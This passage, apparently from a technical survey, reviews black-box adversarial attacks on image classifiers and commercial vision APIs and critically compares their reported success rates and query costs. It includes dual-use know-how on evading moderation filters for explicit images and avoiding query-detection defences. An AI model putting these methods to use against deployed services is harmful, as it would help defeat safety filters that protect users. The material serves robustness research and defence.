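Here $g$ is the quantity the attacker wants to change, such as the score for a chosen label, and $e_i$ is 1 at position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. As $h$ shrinks, the estimate approaches the true slope. Ilyas and colleagues count 536,406 queries for a single gradient on a 299-by-299-pixel colour image, two for each colour value of each pixel.

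The success rate also depends on the choice of $g$. When a classifier is confident, changing one pixel may not change its probability for the true label at all. *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses the difference between the log-probabilities of the true label and the runner-up, which is more sensitive. In a single-step attack on a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255, this raised the success rate from 49.1% to 86.0%.

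Ilyas and colleagues cut the cost by changing all the numbers at once. Their method, a form of natural evolution strategies (NES), adds random noise to the picture many times and averages the noise patterns, weighting each by the score it produced:

$$\hat{\nabla} F(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i \, F(x + \sigma u_i)$$

Each pattern $u_i$ holds one normally distributed random number for each pixel value in the picture. $F$ is the target's score for the chosen label, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $n$ is the number of queries. The patterns come in opposite pairs, $u$ and $-u$, so each pair measures how fast the score changes along one random direction.

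Suppose a picture has four numbers, and the true slopes of the score are 3, −1, 2 and 0.5. Finite differences would take eight queries. With NES, the attacker might try the directions (1, −1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, 1), using only plus and minus one for simplicity. The score rises at a rate of 6.5 along the first and 0.5 along the second. Weighting the directions by these rates and averaging gives (3.5, −3, 3, 3.5). The sizes are wrong, but projected gradient descent uses only the signs, which are all correct. This estimate took four queries, though less lucky directions would have got some signs wrong.

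The reduction in queries is much larger for real pictures. As a compromise, Bhagoji and colleagues also tried applying finite differences to random groups of numbers instead of single ones.

| Queries for one step | MNIST (784 numbers) | CIFAR-10 (3,072) | 299 × 299 colour picture (268,203) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences | 1,568 | 6,144 | 536,406 |
| Finite differences in groups of eight | 196 | 768 | 67,052 |
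| NES with $n$ = 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

An NES estimate from 50 queries is very rough because it uses only 25 random directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions. Its cosine with the true gradient is about √(25/268,203), or 0.01. That is no better than the gradient of a different ImageNet network, for which Liu and colleagues measured cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 in 2016. But NES errors are random and mostly cancel over many steps, whereas a surrogate network's errors tend to persist. If the true gradient stayed constant, combining 231 steps with fresh directions would raise the cosine to roughly 0.15.

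A rough estimate of the gradient may well be enough. In an experiment in *Prior Convictions* (2018), a single-step attack used the correct sign for a random 20% of the gradient's components and random signs for the rest, so about 60% of all signs were right, compared with 50% by guessing. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. Later methods are designed to improve the trade-off between accuracy and the number of queries. *AutoZOOM* (2018) averages over an adjustable number of random directions, and *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) estimates only the signs.

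### Three levels of access to one ImageNet classifier

Ilyas and colleagues tested their attacks on InceptionV3, a public ImageNet network with 78% accuracy, and restricted their own access to it in three ways. They always targeted a randomly chosen label, and their L-infinity budget of 0.05 let them change each pixel value by at most about 13 on the 0-to-255 scale.

In the query-limited setting, the attacker sees the probabilities of all 1,000 labels but can make only a limited number of queries, here a million per picture. The attack is projected gradient descent with NES estimates in place of the true gradient.

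In the partial-information setting, the attacker sees only the top label and its probability. The target label is not on top for the original picture, so the attacker has no score to improve. The attack therefore starts from a photograph of the target class and gradually moves it closer to the original picture, using NES to keep the target label on top.

In the label-only setting, the attacker sees no probabilities at all and has to construct a substitute. The attack makes 50 slightly different random versions of the current picture and counts how many still get the target label. If most of them do, the picture is probably well inside the target class.

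| What the attacker sees | Pictures | Success rate | Median queries | Largest possible gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 | 0.8 |
| The top label and its probability | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 | 6.4 |
| The top label only | 100 | 90% | 2,700,000 | 10 |

Ilyas and colleagues give no white-box rate, so the last column assumes the maximum of 100%, and even then the gaps are small. The query counts differ far more than the success rates. Withholding the probability from the attacker multiplied the median number of queries by 54, about what one would expect if each score takes 50 queries to construct. The label-only rate is less certain, because with 100 pictures its 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94%.

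Some images take far more queries than the median. An earlier version of the work, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* by Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), reports a mean of 24,780 queries for the query-limited attack at the same budget and success rate, more than twice the median.

### Estimated and true gradients on the same networks

Bhagoji and colleagues provide the missing white-box baseline, though on smaller images, in a later version of their paper, *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*. They ran the same ten-step attack on two CIFAR-10 networks with true and with estimated gradients, using a perturbation budget of 8/255.

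| Network and goal | True gradient | Finite differences, 61,440 queries | Groups of eight, about 8,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, any wrong label | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| ResNet-32, a chosen label | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| ResNet-28-10, a chosen label | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Black-box attacks using full finite differences succeeded as often as white-box attacks. With about an eighth of the queries, the gap in success rate was at most 6 percentage points, although the targeted images made with fewer queries on ResNet-32 had a 41% larger average L2 distortion.

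The success rates were also close when the white-box attack was weak. Against ResNet-32, a single-step attack towards a chosen label succeeded on 23.5% of pictures with the true gradient and 23.0% with the estimated gradient.

Bhagoji and colleagues also tested an attack they describe as equivalent to NES. It reached 88.0% success on ResNet-32 with 7,680 queries when any wrong label counted, a gap of 12 points. They found the attack sensitive to its settings and were comparing it with their own method, so better tuning might have narrowed the difference.

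Querying the target also removed the need for a surrogate that resembles it. In Bhagoji and colleagues' 2017 tests, adversarial images made on ResNet-28-10 fooled ResNet-32 99.0% of the time but a simpler convolutional network only 33.7% of the time. Random noise alone caused errors on 22.2% of images in the simpler network. Estimating gradients by finite differences succeeded on 100% of images against both networks. When the attack had to produce a chosen label, transfer to the simpler network succeeded on at most 5.9% of images, while finite differences succeeded on 99.0%.

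### From one photograph to fifty on Google's service

Google Cloud Vision is harder to attack than a local network because it returns a list of varying length from an unpublished set of labels, with scores that don't appear to be probabilities. Ilyas and colleagues used their partial-information attack to make the service label a photograph of skiers as a dog, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, twice that of the InceptionV3 tests. The service labeled the altered photograph "Dog" with a score of 91%, though it still listed "Snow" at 84%.

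This result in the 2018 paper is based on one photograph. The 2017 version adds an untargeted example, where the attack suppressed the gun-related labels on a picture of a rifle. The researchers don't report how many queries either picture took or how many other pictures they tried. The two examples prove that such an attack can work on the service, but they aren't enough to calculate a success rate. Ilyas and colleagues contrast their 94% success rate with the 18% that transfer attacks achieved on Clarifai, but they measured the 94% on InceptionV3 on their own machine, so the comparison is partly between two different targets.

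*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) reports the first substantial success rate on Google's service. Its method, SimBA, is a random search and doesn't estimate a gradient. It takes a small step in a random direction, for example by changing one colour value of one pixel, and keeps the step if the score for the true label falls. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, and if that fails too, it moves on to another direction. Each update takes about 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

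SimBA caused ResNet-50 to mislabel 98.6% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the model had classified correctly, using an average of 1,665 queries. In the same comparison, the NES attack succeeded on 85.4% with an average of 28,174 queries. Square Attack, the black-box component of AutoAttack, is also a random search. It changes the colours inside a randomly placed square by the maximum amount allowed, keeps the change if it helps, and uses smaller squares as the attack progresses.

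Guo and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision with 50 random images and counted an attack as successful if it removed the three labels that originally ranked highest. Within 5,000 calls, SimBA succeeded on about 70% of the images, compared with 25% for an attack that used only labels. With 50 images, the 95% confidence interval for SimBA's success rate is about 56% to 81%.

This rate depends on an unusual definition of success. Removing three labels is harder than changing one, but the new labels can be plausible. In Guo and colleagues' example, the service labels camera equipment "Weapon" and "Gun" after the attack, but it had already listed both labels lower down beforehand. They also set no L-infinity budget. With the step size from their ImageNet tests, 5,000 calls could change an image by an L2 distance of at most 14.

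Clarifai's filter for sexual images was an easier target, because it has just two classes and returns a score for each. Bhagoji and colleagues misled it on 20 of the 21 images they had selected (95.2%), with around 200 queries per image.

### When the service returns only a label

Finite differences fail when the classifier returns only labels, but the distance to the nearest change of label is easier to measure. The attacker alters the image in some direction until the label changes, then uses binary search to find the exact point where it changes. The attack can then work to reduce that distance.

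Early boundary attacks start from a picture that already has a wrong label and move along the boundary between labels towards the original picture. Later ones sample random points near the boundary to estimate the direction perpendicular to it. RayS, a method designed for L-infinity budgets, changes every pixel value by the same amount and searches only over the signs of the changes. It flips the signs in large blocks, keeps the flips that shorten the distance to the boundary, and continues with smaller blocks.

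Two papers from 2026 attack classifiers using only the labels they return. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) improves on RayS with DPAttack, which chooses its starting pattern based on the image's mix of coarse and fine detail. It was tested on 200 ImageNet photographs, and any wrong label counted as a success. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen et al., 2026) tries to make the classifier return a chosen label, and was tested on 1,000 photographs. It makes varied versions of one photograph from the target class and uses them to find a direction of change that leads to that class.

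| Query limit per picture | Any wrong label, ResNet-50, budget 0.05 | A chosen label, DenseNet-121, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.0% | not given |
| 500 | 92.0% | 17.1% |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 24.6% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 35.6% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 40.2% |

The targeted attack did much worse, although it could change each pixel by four times as much, up to 51 of the 255 steps. Starting with more photographs of the target class helped more than extra queries did. With 30 photographs instead of one, Yuan and colleagues reached a 77.4% success rate within 5,000 queries.

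DPAttack's untargeted attacks needed an average of 180 queries under a 3,000-query limit, far fewer than the averages of 30,000 to 123,407 that Guo and colleagues listed in 2019 for label-only attacks on ResNet-50. Part of the reduction comes from allowing larger changes to the picture. The older attacks made changes with an average L2 length of 6 to 7, while moving all 150,528 numbers by 0.05 gives a length of about 19. The number of queries also depends on the model attacked. Against a large CLIP model, a network trained on pictures and their captions, DPAttack succeeded on 78.5% of pictures within 1,000 queries and needed a limit of 15,000 to reach 98%.

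Liu, Zhang and colleagues also tried four commercial services. At a budget of 0.05, the version of DPAttack that adapts to each picture succeeded on 100% of pictures on Google Cloud Vision and Imagga, 90% on Baidu and 75% on Tencent. It used an average of about 20 queries on each service. These rates are hard to compare with SimBA's 70%, because by the paper's formula an attack succeeds as soon as the top label changes. On a service with many overlapping labels, an attack could succeed by replacing one reasonable description with another.

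The query counts are low, and the adaptive version uses about 15 queries to choose its pattern, so most successful attacks must have ended after very little further search. Adding random noise of the same size to the same pictures would show how many of these labels were simply unstable.

### Do enough queries close the gap?

An attacker who gets precise scores for all labels and has no query limit can closely approximate the true gradient with finite differences. The attacker can then run the white-box method itself and should succeed about as often as with white-box access. Measurements support this for undefended networks at perturbation limits of 8/255 to 13/255, even when the attacker must produce a chosen label. When the attacker saw only labels and any wrong label counted as success, 3,000 queries were enough on ResNet-50 at a limit of 0.05.

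Extra queries help only if the attack method can use them. Guo and colleagues tested a version of SimBA that at first searches only coarse patterns. It was faster on most pictures, but in targeted attacks it failed on about 2.5% of pictures after 60,000 queries, while the version that changes single pixels eventually succeeded on all of them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that HopSkipJump, an older boundary attack, succeeded on 20.5% of pictures within 500 queries and on 21.0% within 5,000.

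Imprecise scores can also make gradient estimation fail. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded the probabilities to two decimal places, none of their attacks succeeded on more than 28.0% of pictures. But they hadn't adapted the attacks to the rounding, and rounding wouldn't affect an attack that uses only labels. Rounding probably forces the attacker to use a method that needs more queries, rather than preventing the attack.

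Errors in the gradient estimate reduce attack success more on defended networks. On a CIFAR-10 network that Bhagoji and colleagues had trained on iterative adversarial examples, attacks using the true gradient succeeded on 57.3% of pictures, and those using full finite differences on 54.6%. With groups of eight, the rate was 42.4%, 15 points below the true gradient, compared with a gap of 1 point on the undefended version of the same network.

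When an attacker wants a chosen label, much of the disadvantage of black-box access is in the number of queries rather than the success rate. When Ilyas and colleagues' attack had only labels instead of full probabilities, its success rate fell by only 9 points, but its median number of queries rose 234-fold. A white-box attacker might need a few dozen gradient computations for the same picture. If a service stops the attacker after 5,000 queries, the success rate falls too. Yuan and colleagues' attack trails a white-box attack on DenseNet-121 by about 60 points with one photograph of the target class and 23 with thirty, assuming the white-box attack would succeed nearly every time at a budget of 0.2.

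SimBA's test on Google Cloud Vision stopped at 5,000 calls, so we don't know whether the 30% of images on which it failed needed more queries or a different method. Calls to a commercial service cost money, and a long series of nearly identical pictures can reveal an attack. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested this with Blacklight, a defence that looks for such series. It detected the older label-only attacks on 95% to 100% of pictures, usually within about a dozen queries. DPAttack avoided detection entirely once the researchers added random noise to its queries, and it succeeded on 43% of pictures within 100 queries.

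## Transfer attacks on four cloud platforms

A transfer attack avoids the long series of similar queries that can reveal a query attack, because the service receives each image only once. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), Mao, Fu and colleagues tested such attacks on Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba Cloud. They made 36,000 adversarial images for each of two tasks, recognising objects and classifying faces as male or female, compared with the 400 that Liu and colleagues sent to Clarifai in 2016.

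### The 180 settings

A setting combines one surrogate with one attack method. Most of the surrogates were ResNets with 18, 34 or 50 layers. The researchers trained each depth, with and without pretraining on all of ImageNet, on three versions of the training data: plain, randomly distorted, or mixed with adversarial examples. These 18 surrogates and nine attack methods make 162 settings, and VGG-16 and Inception V3 account for the other 18.

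For the object task, Mao and colleagues trained the surrogates on only ten ImageNet classes, with about 500 images per class. They then perturbed 20 images from each class, producing 200 adversarial images per setting. The images measured 512 by 512 pixels, and the L-infinity budget was 0.1, or about 25 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. They concede that changes of this size can leave faint visible noise, and call the experiment a stress test.

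### Deciding when a service is wrong

Scoring the answers is difficult for two reasons. First, the service's labels don't match ImageNet's. A service may label a baseball "sports", or split "weapon" into "gun" and "knife". Second, the service returns several labels at once. In an example from Mao and colleagues' conference talk, the labels for a picture of a keyboard are "cat" at 91%, "computer keyboard" at 89% and "computer monitor" at 80%. Scoring only the top label would count this answer as wrong, even though the second label is correct.

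For the first problem, the researchers read each service's labels for the unaltered pictures and listed by hand every one that fit each class. The list for "engine" includes "Motor", "Car" and "Van". For the second, they ignored labels below a confidence threshold of 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for Baidu and Alibaba. The threshold is lower for Baidu and Alibaba because they give many of their labels low scores. An image counts as misclassified only if no label on the list for its true class scores above the threshold, so the keyboard picture doesn't count as a successful attack.

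This test is demanding because the attacker has to remove every acceptable label, not just the top one, but it is lenient in other ways. If "baseball" falls from 60% to 45% on Google and no other acceptable label scores above 50%, the attack has succeeded, even if "baseball" is still the service's top label. The lists of acceptable labels also come only from answers to unaltered pictures, so a sensible synonym that first appears after the attack counts as an error. Mao and colleagues show that too short a list inflates the misclassification rate and too long a list deflates it. They also warn against ranking the services by these results.

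### Average rates and better settings

The misclassification rate averaged 23.2% on Google, 19.3% on Baidu, 7.1% on AWS and 6.4% on Alibaba over the 162 ResNet settings. An attacker who picked a setting at random could expect these rates. The averages ranged from 2.8% to 11.7% in the gender task, which left out Google because its service doesn't classify gender.

The averages combine settings with high success rates and settings with very low ones. Mao and colleagues don't list the rate for each setting, but they fit a linear regression that treats each rate as a sum of contributions from the service, the attack method and the surrogate. Adding the relevant terms gives an estimate for a particular kind of setting. These estimates are rough because the regression assumes that a method adds the same number of percentage points on every service.

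| Service | Average, ResNet surrogates | Carlini and Wagner's attack, ResNet (estimate) | Single step, ResNet (estimate) | Single step, pretrained VGG-16 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 18% | 30% | 45% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 14% | 26% | 42% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 2% | 14% | 29% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 2% | 14% | 30% |

The single-step attack is Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, it roughly doubles the average success rate on Google and Baidu and quadruples it on AWS and Alibaba. In the regression, the attack method, which attackers can choose, explains far more of the variation than the ResNets' depth or training. VGG-16 was about 8 points better than the shallower and deeper versions of VGG, for no obvious reason.

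Mao and colleagues calculate success rates as a share of all the images they sent, without subtracting errors on the unaltered pictures. This inflates the rates by an amount that depends on the service. An attack seldom corrects a wrong answer, so the error rate before the attack was probably no higher than the average rate after it, which is 6.4% on Alibaba and 7.1% on AWS. By the same reasoning, the original error rates on Google and Baidu could be much higher. The researchers describe the four services' accuracy on unaltered pictures as similar, which suggests that all four made few original errors, but they show this accuracy only as a graph over different thresholds.

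The regression's error margin of about 0.4 points on each average is also too small to apply to other pictures. All the settings reuse the same 200 pictures from ten classes, so one class that is hard for a service to classify can shift every rate at once.

The second measure, the matching rate, counts images for which the service returns the surrogate's wrong label. It averaged 10.0% on Google, 9.7% on Alibaba, 3.8% on AWS and 2.9% on Baidu. Mao and colleagues present this as evidence against Liu and colleagues' finding that targeted attacks almost never transfer from a single surrogate, but the two tests differ too much to support that conclusion. Liu and colleagues chose their target labels in advance, whereas seven of the nine attack methods Mao and colleagues used were untargeted, and the "target" for these was whatever wrong label the surrogate gave.

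A picture can also count as a match even if the service still returns the correct label. If a picture of an engine also shows a car, the service might have returned a matching label before the attack. Subtracting the matches on unaltered pictures would remove these cases, but the researchers don't report those matches.

### Why stronger attacks transferred less

Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled the surrogates every time, but the regression estimate of its success rate on AWS and Alibaba was only about 2%. Across the ResNet surrogates, the single-step attack did 12 points better than Carlini and Wagner's and 7 points better than ten steps of projected gradient descent. Mao and colleagues suspect that an attack that uses a lot of information about the surrogate overfits to it, and that the gradient at the original picture is most likely to transfer.

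A simpler explanation is the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises the L2 change, so here it could stop as soon as a wrong label scored higher than the right one. A service whose decision boundary lies slightly further from the original image will still give the right label. The single-step attack changes almost every pixel value by the full 0.1, which gives an L2 change of about 89 in an image with 786,432 values. The ten-step attack has the same L-infinity limit, but a value may go up in one step and down in the next, so the total change is usually smaller.

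The measurements fit this account. The L2 size of the perturbation correlated with the misclassification rate at more than 0.8 on every service, while the L-infinity size correlated at no more than 0.41. Once the researchers removed the part of the L-infinity size that follows from the L2 size, almost no correlation remained. Correlation alone can't confirm the account, because the choice of attack method determines both the size and the direction of the perturbation.

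Pushing images further past the surrogate's decision boundary did not reliably make Carlini and Wagner's attack transfer better. The attack has a setting for the minimum lead that the wrong label must have in the surrogate's raw scores. When the researchers raised this minimum from 60 to 200 for one surrogate, the attack produced about a quarter fewer images, and those images were no more successful against AWS. The wrong label's lead in probability predicted success better than its lead in raw scores.

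### Random noise

To separate the effect of perturbation size from that of gradients, Mao and colleagues perturbed images without using gradients. They randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 0.1 and tested the result on a surrogate model. If the surrogate still gave the right label, they drew new noise, up to 1,000 times per image. The resulting images misled Google in 39.1% of cases, Baidu in 36.7%, Alibaba in 25.4% and AWS in 16.5%.

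The success rates for noise are 9 to 19 points higher than the averages for the gradient attacks. They are also 2 to 12 points higher than the estimates for the single-step attack with ResNet surrogates. Larger changes to the images can't explain this second difference, because the single-step changes are nearly the same size as the noise in both norms. The estimated single-step rate exceeds the noise rate only when VGG-16 is the surrogate, by 5 to 12 points.

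Given the noise result, much of the gradient attacks' 23% success rate on Google at this budget may come from degrading the image rather than from the surrogate's gradients. The gradients add between 0 and about 12 percentage points, depending on the surrogate and the service.

The most serious weakness of the noise test is its filter. Because the researchers used the surrogate to select the noise, they measured something between a transfer attack and plain noise. The paper doesn't say whether pictures that survived all 1,000 attempts stayed in the count. If they didn't, the remaining pictures were easier than average. This could matter because, elsewhere in the paper, pictures that the surrogate got wrong before any attack produced more successful adversarial images than the others. Sending a single unfiltered noise pattern for each of the 200 pictures would have removed the doubt, but the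 researchers don't report such a test.

Errors on the unaltered pictures also affect the noise rates, but they can't account for most of the rate on Alibaba. If Alibaba misclassified at most 6.4% of the unaltered pictures, the noise caused new errors on at least 19% of all pictures. The same calculation for AWS gives at least 9%.

Liu and colleagues tested five open networks that were about as sensitive to noise of this size as the cloud services, but gradient attacks caused far more misclassifications in these networks than noise did. Gradients added much more to an attack when the surrogate and the target had learned the same thousand classes from the same data than when the surrogate had learned ten classes and the target was a commercial service.

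*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) separates average-case robustness, which concerns ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur, from worst-case robustness, which concerns small changes tailored to the classifier. The noise result shows that these services had a weakness in average-case robustness. It doesn't show how they would fare against an attacker who had their weights, so it doesn't support the conclusion that gradients are of little use against cloud services in general.

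### Greyscale, rotation and salt-and-pepper noise

Other researchers used no surrogate model. *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (2017) reports that adding enough noise always made the service return irrelevant labels. Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, say that study needed 14.25% impulse noise on average. They tested four simple changes on Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai: Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white dots), rotation, and either keeping a single colour channel or turning the picture grey. They report a success rate of about 100% on every service except Amazon's, where it was about 50%.

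These figures are much higher than Mao and colleagues' noise rates, mainly because of how Goodman and Wei count. They attacked 100 pictures of cats and counted any top label other than "cat" as a success. Microsoft's service labelled only 58 of the 100 pictures correctly before the attack, so an attacker who changed nothing would have scored 42% there. The other three services labelled 97 to 99 correctly, so errors made before the attack explain very little of their results. But the label "animal" for a noisy cat also counts as a successful attack, while a list of acceptable labels might include it.

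The changes could also be large, such as a 180-degree rotation that turns the cat upside down. A fifth attack, which blends the picture with a background image, reached about 100% success when the original made up only 10% to 20% of the result. It is hard to count a service as wrong for describing the background in such a picture.

A newer test avoids several of these problems, though its task is different. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 sexually explicit pictures to try to get them past three moderation services, which decide whether a picture is safe to publish. They counted only the pictures each service had flagged before they were altered, between 912 and 985 per service, so pictures the service had already missed can't inflate the success rates. For salt-and-pepper noise, they used the strongest level that kept a standard measure of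 structural similarity to the original at 0.6 or higher.

| Change to the picture | Amazon Rekognition | Google SafeSearch | OpenAI omni-moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 45.5% | 31.7% | 30.4% |
| Inverted colours | 44.0% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Greyscale | 1.8% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% |

Noise still changes roughly a third to a half of the decisions, while converting images to greyscale now changes almost none. The comparison with 2019 is loose because a moderation service only has to detect explicit content, not name it. Still, Amazon's service was the hardest to mislead in Goodman and Wei's test and the easiest in this one, so a service's resistance to simple changes in one task is a poor guide to its resistance in another.

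### Newer attacks on the same services

Some earlier transfer attacks did far better than Mao and colleagues' averages. Goodman (2020), in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service*, reports more than 90% success on Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai with a ResNet-152 surrogate. His attack also tries to change the features in the surrogate's last convolutional layer, assuming that commercial services rely on similar features. However, he used the same cat pictures and the same strict requirement that the top label be "cat", and he trained the surrogate on the pictures he attacked.

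Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, point out that Mao and colleagues used only conventional attacks from before 2017. Zhao and colleagues tested 24 methods on Google Cloud Vision, using 100 images for each and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Projected gradient descent succeeded on 55% of the images and the best method on 94%. For Mao and colleagues' test on Google, the regression estimates a success rate of only about 23% for projected gradient descent, even with a larger budget. Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring, because Zhao and colleagues count any change of the top label as a success, even one from "dog" to "puppy".

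Zhao and colleagues ran no noise test on Google, but some of their results suggest that its top label is easily disturbed. Most of the iterative methods succeeded on 55% to 68% of images on Google, although their success rates on the open network DenseNet-121 ranged from 62% to nearly 100%. One method did worse than projected gradient descent on DenseNet-121 but better on Google. With 100 images per method, differences of ten points could easily be chance.

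The success of the best methods is harder to explain by noise or perturbation size alone. These methods use a generator, a second network trained to produce perturbations that fool the surrogate. The most successful generator typically changed each pixel value by about 14 steps and reached a 94% success rate, while an older momentum-based method made slightly larger changes and reached 61%. The pattern of the perturbation must therefore have mattered, and the generator had learned that pattern from a surrogate.

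Some services can mislabel many images even before an attack. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked the labelling services of Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Their method averages the gradients at several points around the current image, so the result depends less on details of the surrogate model. They report accuracy before and after the attack, so attack success can be counted in two ways. The last column assumes that the attack corrected none of the original errors.

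| Service | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success, all images | Success, images right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 81.3% | 15.7% | 84% | 81% |
| Baidu | 48.5% | 10.9% | 89% | 78% |
| Huawei | 64.3% | 21.7% | 78% | 66% |
| Tencent | 47.0% | 13.9% | 86% | 70% |

Among images that the services had labelled correctly before the attack, Alibaba's was misled slightly more often than Baidu's. Baidu's had the highest overall error rate on the attacked images, but more than half of its errors were present before the attack.

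Other tests from 2025 give similar rates for strong attacks. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) reports 86% on Baidu and 80% on Alibaba, using 50 images that the services had classified correctly before the attack. In *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025), the rates on Alibaba range from 11.6% for a weak method to 92.5% for the strongest. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) tests Baidu's service, which has more than 100,000 categories, and measures success in two ways, by whether the correct label is no longer ranked first and by whether it drops out of the top five. Its new method beats the other methods by at least 5% on both measures, but the test used 60 images, so a 5-point lead is only three images.

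None of these newer tests repeats the 180 settings, and the services may have changed in the intervening years, but the tests do show that transfer attacks can exceed Mao and colleagues' averages. On Alibaba's service, judging by the 6.4% average alone, the gap between black-box and white-box success could be as large as 94 points. Niu and colleagues used a smaller budget and succeeded on about 81% of images that were classified correctly before the attack, so the gap at that budget is at most about 19 points.

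## How image encoding and resizing weaken attacks on an API

In a query attack on a hosted classifier, the attacker saves each picture as an image file and sends it to the service's API, the interface through which programs submit requests. The service decodes the file and resizes or crops the picture to the size its network expects before classifying it. According to *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019), earlier research on black-box attacks typically left out this preprocessing. Most of the high success rates for query attacks come from networks that researchers ran on their own machines.

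### The same attacks with and without the API

In a short workshop paper, *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (2025), Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom argue that such tests make the attacks look more effective than they are. Their longer paper, *Distributed Black-box Attack against Image Classification Cloud Services* (2022, revised 2025), gives the details. They ran three query attacks on local models and through an API, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one from each class. Each attack had an L-infinity budget of 0.05, or about 13 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and at most 1,000 queries per picture.

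The API was DeepAPI, the researchers' own server on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so the comparison includes no commercial service. But because they had the weights of every network they attacked, they could compare local attacks with attacks through the API.

SimBA, the random search that changes one colour value at a time, succeeded on about 5% of pictures in both settings. Square Attack succeeded less often through the API and needed more queries. Success fell more for Bandits, which estimates gradients and starts each estimate from the previous one. The paper shows the rates for Square Attack and Bandits only in charts.

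SimBA's 5% success rate is far below the 98.6% that Guo and colleagues measured on ResNet-50, but the limits here were much stricter. Their median attack took 944 queries, so a limit of 1,000 would have stopped nearly half of their attacks before they succeeded. They also changed each colour value by 0.2, four times the budget here. SimBA makes at most one change per query and never changes the same value twice, so 1,000 queries at 0.05 can produce an L2 change of at most √1000 × 0.05, or about 1.6, compared with an average of 3.98 for Guo and colleagues' adversarial images. Because SimBA almost always fails locally, the API could hardly lower its success rate further, so its equal rates locally and through the API don't show that the API doesn't weaken attacks.

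### What happens to the picture on the way

Wu and colleagues trace the difference to four causes: JPEG compression, limits on valid pixel values, the larger image the attacker has to search, and pixels that don't affect the resized image.

JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed step size and rounds the result to a whole number. If a pattern has a strength of 43 and the step size is 10, the file stores 4, which the service decodes as 40. If the attack raises the strength to 44, the file still stores 4 and the change disappears. If the attack raises it to 46, the file stores 5, which the service decodes as 50, so a change of 3 becomes a change of 10. A query attack compares the target's outputs for slightly different pictures, so both effects can mislead it.

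An attacker can sometimes avoid the loss from JPEG compression by uploading the picture in a lossless format such as PNG, if the service accepts that format and doesn't compress the picture again. In the example code on DeepAPI's project page, *Deep API* by wuhanstudio, the sender compresses the picture before uploading it.

Even a lossless image file normally stores pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, whereas laboratory attacks often use fractional values and sometimes go outside that range. A service rejects invalid values, so the attacker must limit them to this range. For example, an attack allowed to change each value by up to 13 would raise 250 to 263, but the file can hold at most 255, so the value rises by only 5.

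Rounding may explain part of the loss for Bandits. The attack's random noise is typically $1/\sqrt{d}$ per value, where $d$ is the number of values in the image. That is 0.66 of a step for a 224 by 224 pixel image and 0.34 of a step for a 500 by 375 one, before the attack scales the noise further. If the scaling shrinks the noise, rounding to whole steps would erase most of it.

Resizing makes the search itself harder. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million values, 21 times as many as the 224-by-224 picture that the network may receive. Many of them don't affect the result at all. Bilinear resizing, a common method, calculates each new pixel from the nearest old ones. Take a row of eight grey pixels that a service shrinks to two:

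100, 120, 140, 160, 60, 80, 100, 120

The centre of the first new pixel lies between the second and third old pixels, so its value is (120 + 140) / 2 = 130. The second new pixel is (80 + 100) / 2 = 90. The other four old pixels do not affect either value.

| Change to the original row | Change to the first new pixel |
|---|---|
| First pixel +12 | 0 |
| Second pixel +12 | +6 |
| Second pixel +12, third pixel −12 | 0 |
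| Second and third pixels +12 | +12 |

Shrinking a full-size image to a quarter of its width and height can leave each new pixel dependent on only four of the sixteen pixels in its original block. SimBA would waste three quarters of its attempts on the other twelve, and a change to one of the four would be about a quarter as large when it reached the network. Square Attack starts with vertical stripes, and if these are one pixel wide, neighbouring stripes with opposite signs can cancel. Some image libraries average over the whole block instead, which gives every pixel an effect but makes each effect even smaller.

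### Attacks that begin after the resizing

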